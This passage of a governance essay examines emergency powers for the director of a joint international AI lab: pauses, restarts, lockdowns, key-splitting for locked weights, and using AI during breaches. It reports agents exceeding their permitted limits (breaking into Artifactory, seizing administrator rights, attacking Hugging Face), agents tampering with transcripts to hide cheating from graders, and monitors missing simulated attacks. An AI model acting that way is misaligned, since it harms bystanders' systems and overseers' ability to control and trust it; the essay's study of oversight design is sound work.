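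The article's wording lets the Director-General use this power to loosen limits as well as tighten them. A Director-General could argue that the world urgently needed a defensive model and raise the training limit so that someone could build it. MIRI's *Summary* describes the changes only as emergency updates, without specifying a direction. However, Scher and colleagues write in their notes on another article that the treaty would resist short-term pressure to relax its thresholds, because relaxing them takes consensus in the Executive Council. They may have intended the emergency power for tightening only, or expected a veto to stop any loosening.

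Loosening the limits for thirty days could do permanent damage. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip performs about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations in thirty days at half its nominal speed. With 7,800 of these chips, a developer could complete a run ten times the permitted size before the change expired, and restoring the old limit would not delete the model. Tightening the limits by mistake would delay some legitimate work by a month. Anyone adapting this clause for a joint lab should therefore allow it to be used only to tighten limits.

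The draft has a separate rule for pauses. If a monitored run shows worrying capabilities or behaviour, the technical body can pause that run or a whole class of runs "until it deems it safe" to proceed. The article sets no time limit and doesn't define "safe". A pause of a single run could therefore last for years, even though an emergency change to a general limit would expire after a month. An open-ended pause suits a treaty intended to hold AI back, but it suits a joint lab less well because the lab's members would have paid for the run.

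The same draft has a better model for a pause order in its rules for states that act against a prohibited AI project abroad. Such a state must publish the purpose of its action, the targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The Executive Council later reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate. A director could put the same information in a pause order in a few lines, even at night, which would make it harder to invent new conditions later.

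### Joint labs and AI companies

The designs for joint labs give less guidance on restarts. In the CERN blueprint, the Executive Director could presumably restart a run that they had paused, unless the restart counted as a significant decision about scaling up. In Forethought's scheme, the United States could approve a restart alone, unless the restart counted as a major decision. Any founding government could then use its access to the kill switches to stop the work again the next day. Hausenloy and colleagues don't say who could let an aborted run resume.

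Companies have clearer rules for stopping than for restarting. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for responders puts the burden on whoever wants to continue, so the default in cases of doubt is to pause. OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Axios describes no equivalent rule for ending a pause. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic generally decided for themselves when to resume, except while a US government order kept two of Anthropic's models offline.

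The companies' written policies do little to fill the gap. Perez found that OpenAI, in its Preparedness Framework, promises to halt further development of a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold until it has specified safeguards of a matching standard. This at least sets a condition for continuing, although OpenAI itself judges whether it has met it. Anthropic's policy commits it to delaying development and deployment in two of three scenarios about its competitors, and Google DeepMind's policy provides for withholding a deployment. None of the three policies provides for halting a model that is already running.

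A joint lab should not restart a model just because its monitors have raised no alarms, which is weak evidence when monitors miss many attacks. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring against 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. Axios reports that the monitoring never caught 20 of them and caught only eight every time. These figures appear to come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, so the monitoring may have improved since.

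### Restarts in existing AI law

The founders of a joint lab can't copy a restart clause from existing law. Among forty instruments, Perez found seven with binding rules on stopping. Only three of those provide a way to stop a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law on "intelligent informatization" and Vietnam's AI law. The other four work indirectly, for example by letting an authority suspend a service.

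The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it "in a safe state", a term the Act doesn't define. An organisation that uses such a system must suspend it if it has reason to consider the system a risk, but the Act doesn't specify when the organisation may switch it back on. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or limb. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government and no dedicated institution supports it. Vietnam's authorities can order a temporary suspension after a serious incident.

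Two American bills contain useful provisions on pausing. California's PAUSE Act, which did not pass, concerned companion chatbots. If a user showed credible signs of crisis twice within 72 hours, the operator would have had to stop the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had reviewed the case and decided what to do. Though narrow, the bill specified who would end the pause and what they had to examine first. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to preserve a model's weights and operating records when the government orders a stop, so that the model can be restarted.

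Perez cites the return of Anthropic's withdrawn models, in stages and based on evidence, as an example of structured reopening, which current law almost entirely neglects. A joint lab could do something similar by running a paused model first in a sealed environment, then with a few users, and only later with its former permissions. Perez says the list of forty instruments is probably incomplete, so a good restart clause may exist outside it, but the list includes most of the well-known laws, standards and company policies.

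### Evidence from 1,213 incidents

Perez also used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, to study how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents using the same fixed questions: whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements under rules set in advance and decided the hard cases personally. Excluding incidents in which AI played only an incidental part left 1,213.

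Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these cases, or 80 percent. In 340 of the 972, somebody could have stopped it but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. Of the 241 stops that did happen, most came from an institution such as a company, regulator or court, and only 32 came from built-in technical cut-offs.

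The proposed rule would supply the authority that was missing in most of these cases. But a frontier lab works largely with agents, and in 30 of the 35 incidents where an agentic system could in principle have been stopped but something was missing, the technology was missing rather than the authority. A joint lab therefore needs the technical means to stop its systems as well as a rule that authorizes the director to do so. The 340 unused stops are also a reason not to punish directors for every pause that turns out to be unnecessary.

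The figures are less precise than they look. Before Perez intervened, the two models agreed in 80 percent of cases on what had stopped a system, but in only 60 percent on whether a stop was feasible. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases where the models had agreed and changed five, so both models can make the same mistake. The split between missing authority and missing technology depends heavily on the decision to count deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps.

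For a charter, the main limitation is that the database collects harms, so a director who paused a harmless run for six months to spite a minister would probably never appear in it. The study is good evidence that people often fail to stop harmful systems, but it can't show how often they stop harmless ones or how long those stops last. The risk of misuse has to be estimated by reasoning about what a director could gain.

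### Pauses that never end

If a pause order lasts seven days and the director may renew it freely, the director can keep a run paused for a year by signing 52 orders. A director acting in good faith could still do this, because a director who lifts a pause will be blamed for the next accident, while the delay mainly harms the researchers and the member states.

The safeguard is a time limit on the director's authority. Once it expires, only the council can extend the pause, each time for a fixed period. Two weeks seems about right, since it would have covered OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026, though not Anthropic's halts of several weeks. A three-day limit would have sent nearly all of that year's stops to the council before anyone understood the problem. The council should also be able to lift a pause early.

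A time limit is easy to evade if the director can let an order expire and issue a new one. The charter could forbid a second order based on the same evidence, but the director of a frontier lab could always cite another odd test result. The charter could also cap the total time paused, for example at 30 days in any six months for one project. After reaching the cap, the director could respond to a new danger with a pause of only 48 hours, long enough to reach the council or an emergency panel.

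The charter must also specify what happens if the council fails to vote before the director's time limit expires. The cautious default is to continue the pause while an emergency panel decides, because an automatic restart would restore capabilities that nobody had judged safe.

A director can also prolong a pause by holding back the evidence for ending it. The technical staff who would write the safety case work for the director, who can keep assigning them other tasks. To prevent this, the council needs the right to commission a safety case from someone else. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a team that estimates risks but doesn't manage them. If this team reported directly to the council, the director could not withhold its findings.

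### Pauses as a bargaining tool

Suppose the council is about to cut the lab's budget, and two days before the vote the director pauses the run that the largest contributor cares about most. In the order, the director cites a genuine and worrying test result. Privately, the director tells the members that work could resume quickly if the lab had the money for more safety staff.

Reviewers would not expose this director by checking whether the danger was real. They would have to ask why the director acted on that day and against that run. The director would have to explain the timing if the same test result had been on file for two months, or the choice of run if a similar result in another project had led to no action.

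To guard against misuse, the director must send all member states, at the same time, a written order with the dated evidence and the conditions for ending the pause. Those conditions may concern only the danger. Within a few days, reviewers from outside the director's office compare the order with earlier cases. A director's pause should never put pressure on the council, unlike the countermeasures that international law lets states use to pressure one another.

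A director who knows that reviewers will examine the timing of a pause may hesitate to pause anything in the week of a budget vote, even during a real intrusion. The charter should therefore allow for honest mistakes and reserve dismissal for pauses ordered on a pretext, though reviewers will sometimes be unable to tell the two apart.

### Cutting off one member state

Revoking access is the easiest of the protective powers to turn against a single government. If accounts at one member's ministry start downloading unusual amounts of research data at night, the director has good reason to block them. But a director under pressure from the host state could use a few suspicious logins as an excuse to shut a rival government out of the lab for months.

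The charter can reduce this risk by tying revocation to evidence about particular accounts, devices or keys. The director would have to apply the same criteria to every member and give the affected state clean accounts or a supervised terminal within, say, two days. To block everyone from one state, the director would need the emergency panel's agreement, and the council would have to confirm the block soon afterwards. The state would keep its seat and its vote on other matters whatever happened to its accounts.

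It is harder to decide whether the state should vote on its own exclusion. Letting it vote could allow a large shareholder to block any measure against itself, while barring it could allow the others to exclude a rival whenever it suits them. In Forethought's scheme, the United States has 52 percent of the votes, so leaving it out would let the holders of the other 48 percent decide on its access, which it would be unlikely to accept. Requiring independent investigators to confirm the suspicion first would help under either voting rule.

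The affected state also needs information. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to both the United States and China, without filtering. A joint lab could adopt the same rule for incident reports, but the director should be able to withhold detection methods for a limited time if a state may be behind an intrusion, because a full report would reveal to that state how the lab detected the intrusion.

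### Locking out the overseers

A lockdown can shut out the auditors and inspectors who check on the director. A director under investigation therefore has a motive to declare an emergency. The lockdown might even be justified, since overseers' accounts are attractive targets for intruders.

The charter could list a few overseers whose access no emergency order can remove. They could read logs, orders and camera recordings but not run a model or copy its weights, so a thief who stole their credentials would gain little. If an overseer's account was compromised, the director could suspend it, but the overseer's institution would choose a replacement, who would get access within hours. The lab would also continuously copy its logs to a site that the council controls and that a lockdown would not affect.

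Published proposals support this kind of strong access. Hastings-Woodhouse would give her proposed board the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors have. She also proposes a protected channel for employees to raise safety concerns anonymously with a representative's help. A lockdown should leave such a channel open. Perez argues that supervisors and independent evaluators need an enforceable right to the evidence a stop is based on.

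If overseers can read the logs live, an intruder who takes over an overseer's account could follow the response as it happens. Delaying the overseers' view by a few hours would reduce that danger, but it would also give a dishonest director a few hours to act unseen. Founders who worry more about intruders than about a dishonest director will choose a longer delay.

### Keys that lock but do not unlock

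The safeguards described so far work only if people obey the charter. Cryptography can enforce one part of it by letting the director lock a model so that only several council members acting together can unlock it.

The method uses a pair of matching keys. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a file, but only the private key can decrypt it. The lab gives the director the public key. When the director orders a lock, the lab's machines encrypt the weights and the latest checkpoint, then erase every readable copy. (In practice, they encrypt the large files with a new symmetric key, which is much faster, and use the public key to encrypt that key.) The director can order a lock alone at any hour but can't reverse it without the private key.

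No single person should hold the private key either. A technique called secret sharing splits it among several people, a set number of whom must cooperate to use it. The simplest version uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is the number 7. A computer picks a random slope, say 3, and gives three council members one point each on the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two members can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One member alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a different kind of arithmetic. If more than two members must cooperate, they also use a curve instead of a line.

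If *n* members hold one share each and unlocking takes *k* shares, then *n* − *k* + 1 members can block a restart by refusing to take part. A lab with seven member states therefore has the following choices.

| Shares needed to unlock | Members needed to block a restart | Shares the lab can afford to lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 |

The number of shares needed to unlock the model should match the number of votes needed to restart it. If a restart needs four votes but five shares, three states that lose the vote can still keep the model locked. If it needs five votes but only four shares, four states that lose the vote can still unlock the model. A council with weighted votes can give its larger members more shares.

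The lab would use this lock only for serious cases, such as an intrusion or a model that has tried to escape. After an odd reading during training, an ordinary pause is enough, and the director can lift it quickly if the alarm proves false.

It has weaknesses even there. Like isolation and deletion, it misses any copy that the lab has overlooked or already lost. Losing too many shares would amount to deleting the model, so the members would have to test their shares regularly. Once they unlock the model, its weights are readable again on machines that the lab's staff operate and the host state can seize.

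Others have proposed similar controls for chips. Scher and colleagues mention AI chips that would need continuing approval from several parties to operate, and kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips with operating licences. According to Axios, versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need stronger protection against sophisticated attacks.

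A lock on the weights suits a joint lab better than a permanent kill switch or licences that need every party's approval. The kill switch isn't reversible, and the licences would let any one government close the lab by withholding its consent, without having to name a danger.

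## Using a defensive AI system during a breach of the lab

Suppose the staff of a joint lab detect an intruder in their network one night, and the director orders a lockdown. Engineers cut the outside connections, cancel every account and move the weights into restricted storage. The next morning they find new administrator accounts that nobody on the response team created. The lab has just trained its most capable model, which in early tests found security flaws that the staff and their approved tools had missed. The model might find the intruder too, but the council hasn't approved it for any use and won't vote on it until next month.

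An intruder can return after a lockdown even if staff have removed every program it was running. According to its technical report, OpenAI rebuilt its package store, Artifactory, in July 2026, and its agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours later. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found key material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to make themselves administrators again.

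The director could use AI against the intruder in four ways, each of which gives the AI more power than the one before.

| Use of AI | Is it a deployment? | Can the lab undo it? | What would a lockdown achieve without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run an approved monitoring tool more intensively | No, if its data and permissions stay the same | Yes, by turning it down again | It confines the intruder, but staff search more slowly |
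| Let the unapproved model read copied logs on isolated machines | Yes, because it is a real task | Yes, unless someone steals the weights while the model runs | It confines the intruder while people and approved tools read the logs |
| Let the same model change live systems | Yes, with powerful new permissions | Partly, if staff know what it changed and have backups | It limits the damage while staff rebuild machines themselves, perhaps over days |
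| Let the model act outside the lab's network | Yes, on other people's computers | Often not | It protects what is still in the lab but recovers nothing already stolen |

The strict rule lets the director order only the first use in the table. A critic who finds that too cautious could argue that the director should also be able to order the second, since a model that only reads copies can't break anything. A critic who wants to go further would add the third, arguing that finding an intruder is of little use if nobody can remove it in time.

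### Approved tools and the attack on Hugging Face

If an approved monitor already has access to all login records, a director can have it check every login instead of one in ten, or report weaker signs of trouble, without deploying anything new. Staff will get more false alarms, and the extra checks will take processors from other work.

Hugging Face relied heavily on AI to defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's agents. The agents ran their first command on one of its servers on the afternoon of Saturday 11 July, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's forensic reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 July and the early afternoon of Monday 13 July, including preparations on other companies' systems.

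According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company was already using language models to separate real warnings from the daily noise in its security records, and a combination of these warnings exposed the break-in. The company closed the two routes the intruding agents had used to get in, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 21 July that Hugging Face's security team and its AI agents had detected and stopped the activity before the two companies realised they were investigating the same attack.

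Hugging Face had AI agents read a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the intruder had done. The agents reconstructed the sequence, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours rather than the usual days.

The company had first tried commercial models that ran on their developers' servers, but the models' safety filters blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to outside servers.

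The Hugging Face episode is decent evidence that a defender can remove a very capable AI intruder without a secret, more powerful model of its own. The company credits AI with the detection and analysis, but doesn't say that any AI carried out the repairs. It also removed the intruder without knowing who was attacking.

The defence was slow, though. The agents' last recorded action came almost two days after their first command on a Hugging Face server. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week", which suggests that part of the delay came from trying to reach people over a weekend.

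OpenAI had a similar problem on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders correctly traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. A more capable monitor would have helped little, because staff had already identified the right test and let it continue. Before asking for a stronger model, a director should check whether staff are acting on what the approved tools have already found.

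Hugging Face was also fortunate that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Adrien Carreira, an engineer who helped write the company's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026). It was looking for material related to a test. Thieves might need only minutes to take a joint lab's weights, so a defence that takes two days would not stop them unless the lockdown had already blocked them from getting the weights out.

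### Reading the logs with an unapproved model

The refusals at Hugging Face show that an approved tool can fail just when staff need it. Under the strict rule, a joint lab's director in that position could not switch to another model without the council's approval, even to one that anyone can download. Hugging Face advises other defenders to vet a capable model before an incident and have it ready to run on their own machines. The council could prevent this problem by approving such a model in advance, but the model it approves may not be good enough.

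The argument for letting the director use the lab's new model here is that the model would have very little power. Staff would copy the logs onto machines with no network connection, and the model would write a report for them to check. It would need no credentials, and nobody outside the response team would gain anything. If the report was useless, staff could ignore it and switch the model off.

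One objection is that a model can run only if its weights are readable on working processors, and after a lockdown the weights should be encrypted and in restricted storage. Taking them out while an intruder is still in the building's network would endanger what the director is trying to protect. A lab can largely avoid this risk by keeping a small cluster that has never been connected to anything else, but it would have to buy and set up those machines before the breach.

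A second difficulty is that the intruder wrote some of what the model would read. The decoys at Hugging Face could have led an analyst, human or AI, to the wrong machine. OpenAI found that messages from other agents had drawn some of its models away from their assigned goals, so text planted in the logs might do the same. If the model only writes a report, misleading it would probably waste a few hours.

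A greater worry is that the intruder might be the lab's own model, as it was at OpenAI. A director who gave the logs to an unapproved model could be relying on it to analyze its own actions or those of a closely related model.

The models behind the July attack sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their work to hide cheating from the automated graders. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* cites a finding by METR, one of the two outside investigators, that at least a fifth of the agents were interested in tampering with their own transcripts. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors finally received, and that it found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers. A lab could guard against a dishonest report by having an approved tool read the same logs and sending any disagreements to a person.

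If the lab has separate machines and that kind of check, the strict rule looks hard to defend here, because it would deny the director a faster analysis to prevent a risk that the lab could make quite small. The rule makes more sense without separate machines, because the lab could lose its weights through a mistake.

### Changing live systems

A model that removes an intruder needs permission to delete accounts, replace keys and reinstall machines across the lab, and the intruder wants the same permissions. Staff can restore a deleted account or an altered setting from a backup only if they know what the model changed. They can't recover a secret that the model accidentally sent outside the lab, and they may never recover evidence that it overwrote.

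The main reason for caution is that capable models sometimes go far beyond the task they were given. OpenAI's investigation of its own training and testing found several examples, some of which began with ordinary office work. In May 2026, an agent that had to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not reach tried to break into Artifactory to get them. Another agent had to make a post on a practice website show a particular time, but the site gave it no way to set one. The agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time anyway. It received a reward for this, which made similar behaviour more likely.

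The hacking test behind the July attack produced a larger body of evidence. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22 percent), yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. OpenAI concludes that impossible tasks and great persistence helped lead the agents to exceed their permitted limits.

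Investigators disagree about the agents' goal. OpenAI says they were trying to find the solutions online. Perez quotes the report by METR and Redwood Research, which found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the automated scorer worked. Neither goal was part of their assignment, which was to find and exploit the flaws in the test.

Removing an intruder from a large network could easily become an impossible task of the same kind. The model would have trouble proving that the last hidden account was gone, and it would presumably have instructions to keep looking. A very persistent model might search systems that nobody had asked it to touch, such as those of a member state's ministry that shares data with the lab.

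The comparison has a weakness, because OpenAI ran the agents under unusual conditions. It told them to hack and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The agents also lacked the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI gives its public models. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's instructions and software, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. OpenAI also tried a second model that reviews risky actions before they run, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These are OpenAI's own results, and some are preliminary.

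A director could copy that arrangement. The hundredfold reduction came from the instructions and the surrounding software, so a lab might keep both while switching off the filters that made commercial models useless to Hugging Face. But the result applies to models that OpenAI had studied closely after an accident. A joint lab's new model might respond differently, and staff would have to find out whether it did on live systems during a breach.

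### Acting outside the lab's network

The fourth use would be a counterattack. The model might break into the server holding the stolen files and delete them, or disable the machines used in the attack. The director would first have to know whose machines they were, and finding that out took a week at Hugging Face.

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it still could not tell which model was behind it. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored in an account at a third company, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts how OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them. In its own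 investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory.

If Hugging Face had struck back during the attack, it would probably have hit the wrong people. The agents had sent their traffic through another organisation's application on the cloud service Modal. They had also used an account whose password had leaked and several public web tools. The owners of these systems were bystanders or victims. Damage to their machines might have been permanent, and it wouldn't have stopped the agents, which were running on OpenAI's computers.

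The law is another obstacle. Perez notes that a US executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise action against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. A joint lab would also face a diplomatic problem. If its model broke into a computer in a country outside the project, that country could reasonably regard the intrusion as an attack by all the member states.

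The lab can ask the owner of an outside system to act on its behalf, which is slower but much safer than intervening directly. OpenAI's request to Hugging Face gave nobody a new capability, and it revealed who had attacked. A director should be free to make such requests at any hour. If stolen weights are on a server whose owner refuses to help, the member states can use their police forces and diplomats.

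### Should the director be able to switch the model on?

The serious disagreement is over using the model on live systems, where it could do the most good inside the lab. An AI intruder works quickly, as the 13 hours at Hugging Face show, and doesn't need a council's approval to act. OpenAI expects attackers to start using groups of agents deliberately, and thinks defenders will need to adopt AI more deeply in response. If the lockdown is failing, the intruder may soon have the weights. Thieves could then use the model without any safeguards while the lab was still waiting for the council to approve its first use.

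Suppose the intruder has a 10 percent chance of stealing the weights before the council can vote, and the new model would reduce that to 4 percent. Switching the model on is then the better choice if it has less than a 6 percent chance of causing equally serious harm. A director who has watched the model do well in tests may be confident that the chance is far lower.

Nobody in the lab could know that, however, because the approval process is partly meant to measure it. OpenAI's results show how wide the range could be. If a model exceeded its task in 10 percent of cases under bare test conditions, a hundredfold reduction would cut that to 0.1 percent. Switching the model on would be a mistake at 10 percent but would look like an easy decision at 0.1 percent. At night and under pressure, the director would have to guess which figure was closer for a model that might be related to the intruder.

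A better reply is that if a lockdown fails, the director can take the stronger protective measure of having the machines switched off. An intruder can't copy weights over a network from disks that have no power, so the council would have days to decide whether to use the model. Staff would lose research time and any evidence held only in the machines' working memory. They would also have to rebuild the systems before reconnecting them, though a serious breach would probably require that anyway. In the example, switching off the machines could bring the 10 percent close to zero without trusting an untested model with the whole network.

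Switching everything off works for a lab that mainly does research. It doesn't help if the weights have already been stolen, or if the intruder has physical access to the machines. It would also have been very expensive for Hugging Face, whose customers depend on its platform. If a joint lab ran a model that hospitals used around the clock, a shutdown could hurt patients, and the director would have a much stronger case for using the new model. Founders who plan to offer such services should run them on separate machines, so that the director can shut down the rest of the lab without interrupting them.

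## Responding to another developer's AI incident

Imagine that AI agents built by a company in another country are breaking into hospital networks on three continents, and the company has lost control of them. The joint lab had no part in the incident, but its newest model is better than anything the hospitals have at finding the flaws that the agents exploit. The council has not yet approved that model for any use. The director could pause every training run and lock every door in the lab, but this would not stop the attack.

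Parts of this scenario have already happened. Hugging Face was broken into, and VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The director's four emergency powers would help in such a case only if the attackers were using the joint lab's models or accounts.

### What the lab could send

The first six options in the table are ordered by how much they give away, from least to most. The last option acts on the attacker and sends nothing to the victims.

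| Help | Is it release, deployment or transfer? | Can the lab take it back? | Whose consent does it need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the victims | No | No | Nobody's, though the director should inform the council |
| Send technical details of a flaw | No, unless they reveal how to rebuild the lab's model | No | The council's for working attack code; the software's maintainers should agree when to publish |
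| Lend staff as advisers | No, if they neither use the model nor share its secrets | The staff can come home, but the victims keep the advice | The victims' |
| Run the model inside the lab and send only its findings | Deployment | The lab can stop the model but can't recall the findings | The council's, and the owner's if the model tests a live system |
| Let selected defenders use the model through an interface | Release and deployment | The lab can close the interface, but users keep what they learned | The council's, and in practice the host state's |
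| Hand over the weights | Transfer and release | No | The council's, and that of any state whose export law applies |
| Disable the attacking system | Deployment if an AI model does it, otherwise none of the three | Often not | The council's, and that of the machines' owner or government |

Under the proposed rule, the director can lend staff to the victims but can't run the unapproved model for them. A specialist who tells a hospital how to separate its scanners from the internet is only giving advice. If the specialist asks the model the hospital's questions every evening, the lab has deployed the model. It has arguably released it too, because the hospital is using the model through the specialist.

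The last row of the table shows a gap in the rule. The lab's own security staff could break into and switch off the machines running the attacking agents without releasing, deploying or transferring anything. The director could call this protective, because it reduces what a dangerous system can do, and reversible, because the owner can restart the machines. The rule would then seem to permit a break-in at a foreign company. The charter should therefore limit the director's emergency powers to the lab's own systems.

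A warning cannot be taken back, so on a strict reading of the reversibility requirement, the director could not even phone a hospital to warn it. It makes more sense to treat warnings as ordinary communication, which the director may send at any time, and to restrict only the technical details in them.

### Why a warning can do permanent damage

A warning is dangerous if it reveals a flaw that nobody has repaired. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on a programme for finding such flaws, says that whoever finds a software flaw usually publishes it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch (a corrected version of the software) becomes available, if that is sooner. The delay gives users time to install the patch before attackers can read about the flaw.

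One flaw that Anthropic's model found was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. It let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, so a fake bank site would look legitimate. If Anthropic had published the details before a patch existed, anyone with the right skills could have built such a site. Anthropic was still withholding its full technical analysis when it announced that a patch was available.

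Even a vague warning can reveal too much. If the director tells a thousand hospitals to disconnect a particular remote-access program, the message will probably leak, and other attackers will know which program to examine. Finding the flaw might once have taken them weeks of skilled work, but Anthropic expects models like its own to cut that time considerably.

A general statement is safer than a detailed one. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December 2026, the White House said recent discoveries in cryptography by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This confirms that the companies have found something but gives attackers little they can use. A hospital under attack needs more detail, because its staff have to know what to disconnect.

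Keeping a flaw secret helps less once an attack has started, because at least one attacker already knows about it, though others may not. The director could first tell the software's maintainers and the known victims, then send everyone else instructions without the reasons, and publish the details after most users have installed the patch. These steps would need the council's approval only if the lab sent working attack code or had to run the unapproved model to find the flaw.

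### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

The closest real case is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public. The launch page, *Project Glasswing*, lists eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. In June 2026, about two months after the launch, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced about 150 more, from over 15 countries and in fields such as power, water and healthcare.

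Anthropic selected the partners. It enlarged the group after several weeks of work with its existing partners, the security industry, software maintainers and the US government. It looked for organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet security requirements before it could use the model.

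The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. A bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after someone took over a customer's email account. This case is the closest to an emergency because the fraud was already under way.

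#### Sending only the findings

Anthropic also tried the more restrictive option of running the model in-house and sharing only the results. It scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported 23,019 possible flaws. The table shows what had happened by 22 May to those the model rated as serious.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the model rated as serious | 6,202 |
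| Of these, checked by people, mostly at six outside firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |

Almost one in ten of the checked reports was wrong. A director who sent the model's raw output to a hospital during an attack would send some false alarms to people with no time for them, but the lab would also need time to check the findings first.

By the same date, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. The company points out that many reports were recent and that it may have missed some patches. But it also describes the maintainers, many of them volunteers, as overloaded. Some asked it to send reports more slowly, and serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch.

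#### Risks and control

Anthropic admitted that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It went ahead because it expected many competitors to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, and it wanted to give defenders a head start. Its two updates report no misuse by a partner, but they cover only the first two months, and the company has an interest in making the programme look good. The counts of confirmed flaws are more trustworthy because outside firms did most of the checking.

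A government can also end defenders' access to a model, as the withdrawal of Claude Mythos 5 in June showed. A US export order cut off defenders who, as Perez notes, had received the model under a programme run with the US government. If a joint lab's host state cut off access during an attack, hospitals abroad could lose the model while they were still using it.

OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. When it announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company said it planned to use Daybreak to widen access to the model and loosen its restrictions on hacking. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Daybreak therefore varies the safeguards on a model that the public can also use, whereas the public had no access to Mythos Preview.

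Neither programme was an emergency decision by one person. Anthropic had weeks to consult others before it added its second group of partners. Glasswing is good evidence that a restricted model can help defenders, but it isn't evidence that a director could choose the right defenders overnight.

### How much a council vote would delay the help

Waiting for the council would barely delay fixes for flaws in open-source software. If maintainers need two weeks to write a patch and the council votes within two days, the vote adds about a seventh to the wait, and less once the time users take to install the patch is included. The lab could also send maintainers findings faster than they can handle them.

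Organisations that repair their own code can work much faster. In three weeks, business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7. A hospital under attack may not need a patch. Its engineers may be able to block the agents within an hour if someone can show them how the agents are getting in. In that case, people could die during a two-day wait, which is the strongest argument for letting the director run the model at once.

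But companies could already buy Opus 4.7. Before asking to use an unapproved model, the director should find out whether an approved or commercial one could do the job. The case for acting alone is strong only if no available model is good enough, the victims can act on the findings immediately, and the council can't vote in time. These conditions could all be true at once, but the Glasswing updates don't show how often they are.

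### The duty to help and the risk of seeming to attack

A lab built with public money has a strong moral reason to help if it has the only tool that could protect a hospital. Helping might take a few hours of its computing time. The moral reason is weaker if the lab's model is only slightly better than commercial ones, and Anthropic forecasts that even a clear lead might not last a year.

When Anthropic looks for flaws in a foreign hospital's software, people can see it as a company testing a product. A joint lab belongs to governments, so if it does the same, the hospital's government may suspect seven foreign states of looking for a way in. That suspicion would be reasonable, since some intelligence agencies collect unrepaired flaws for espionage, and a spy could get in through the same flaw as the rogue agents.

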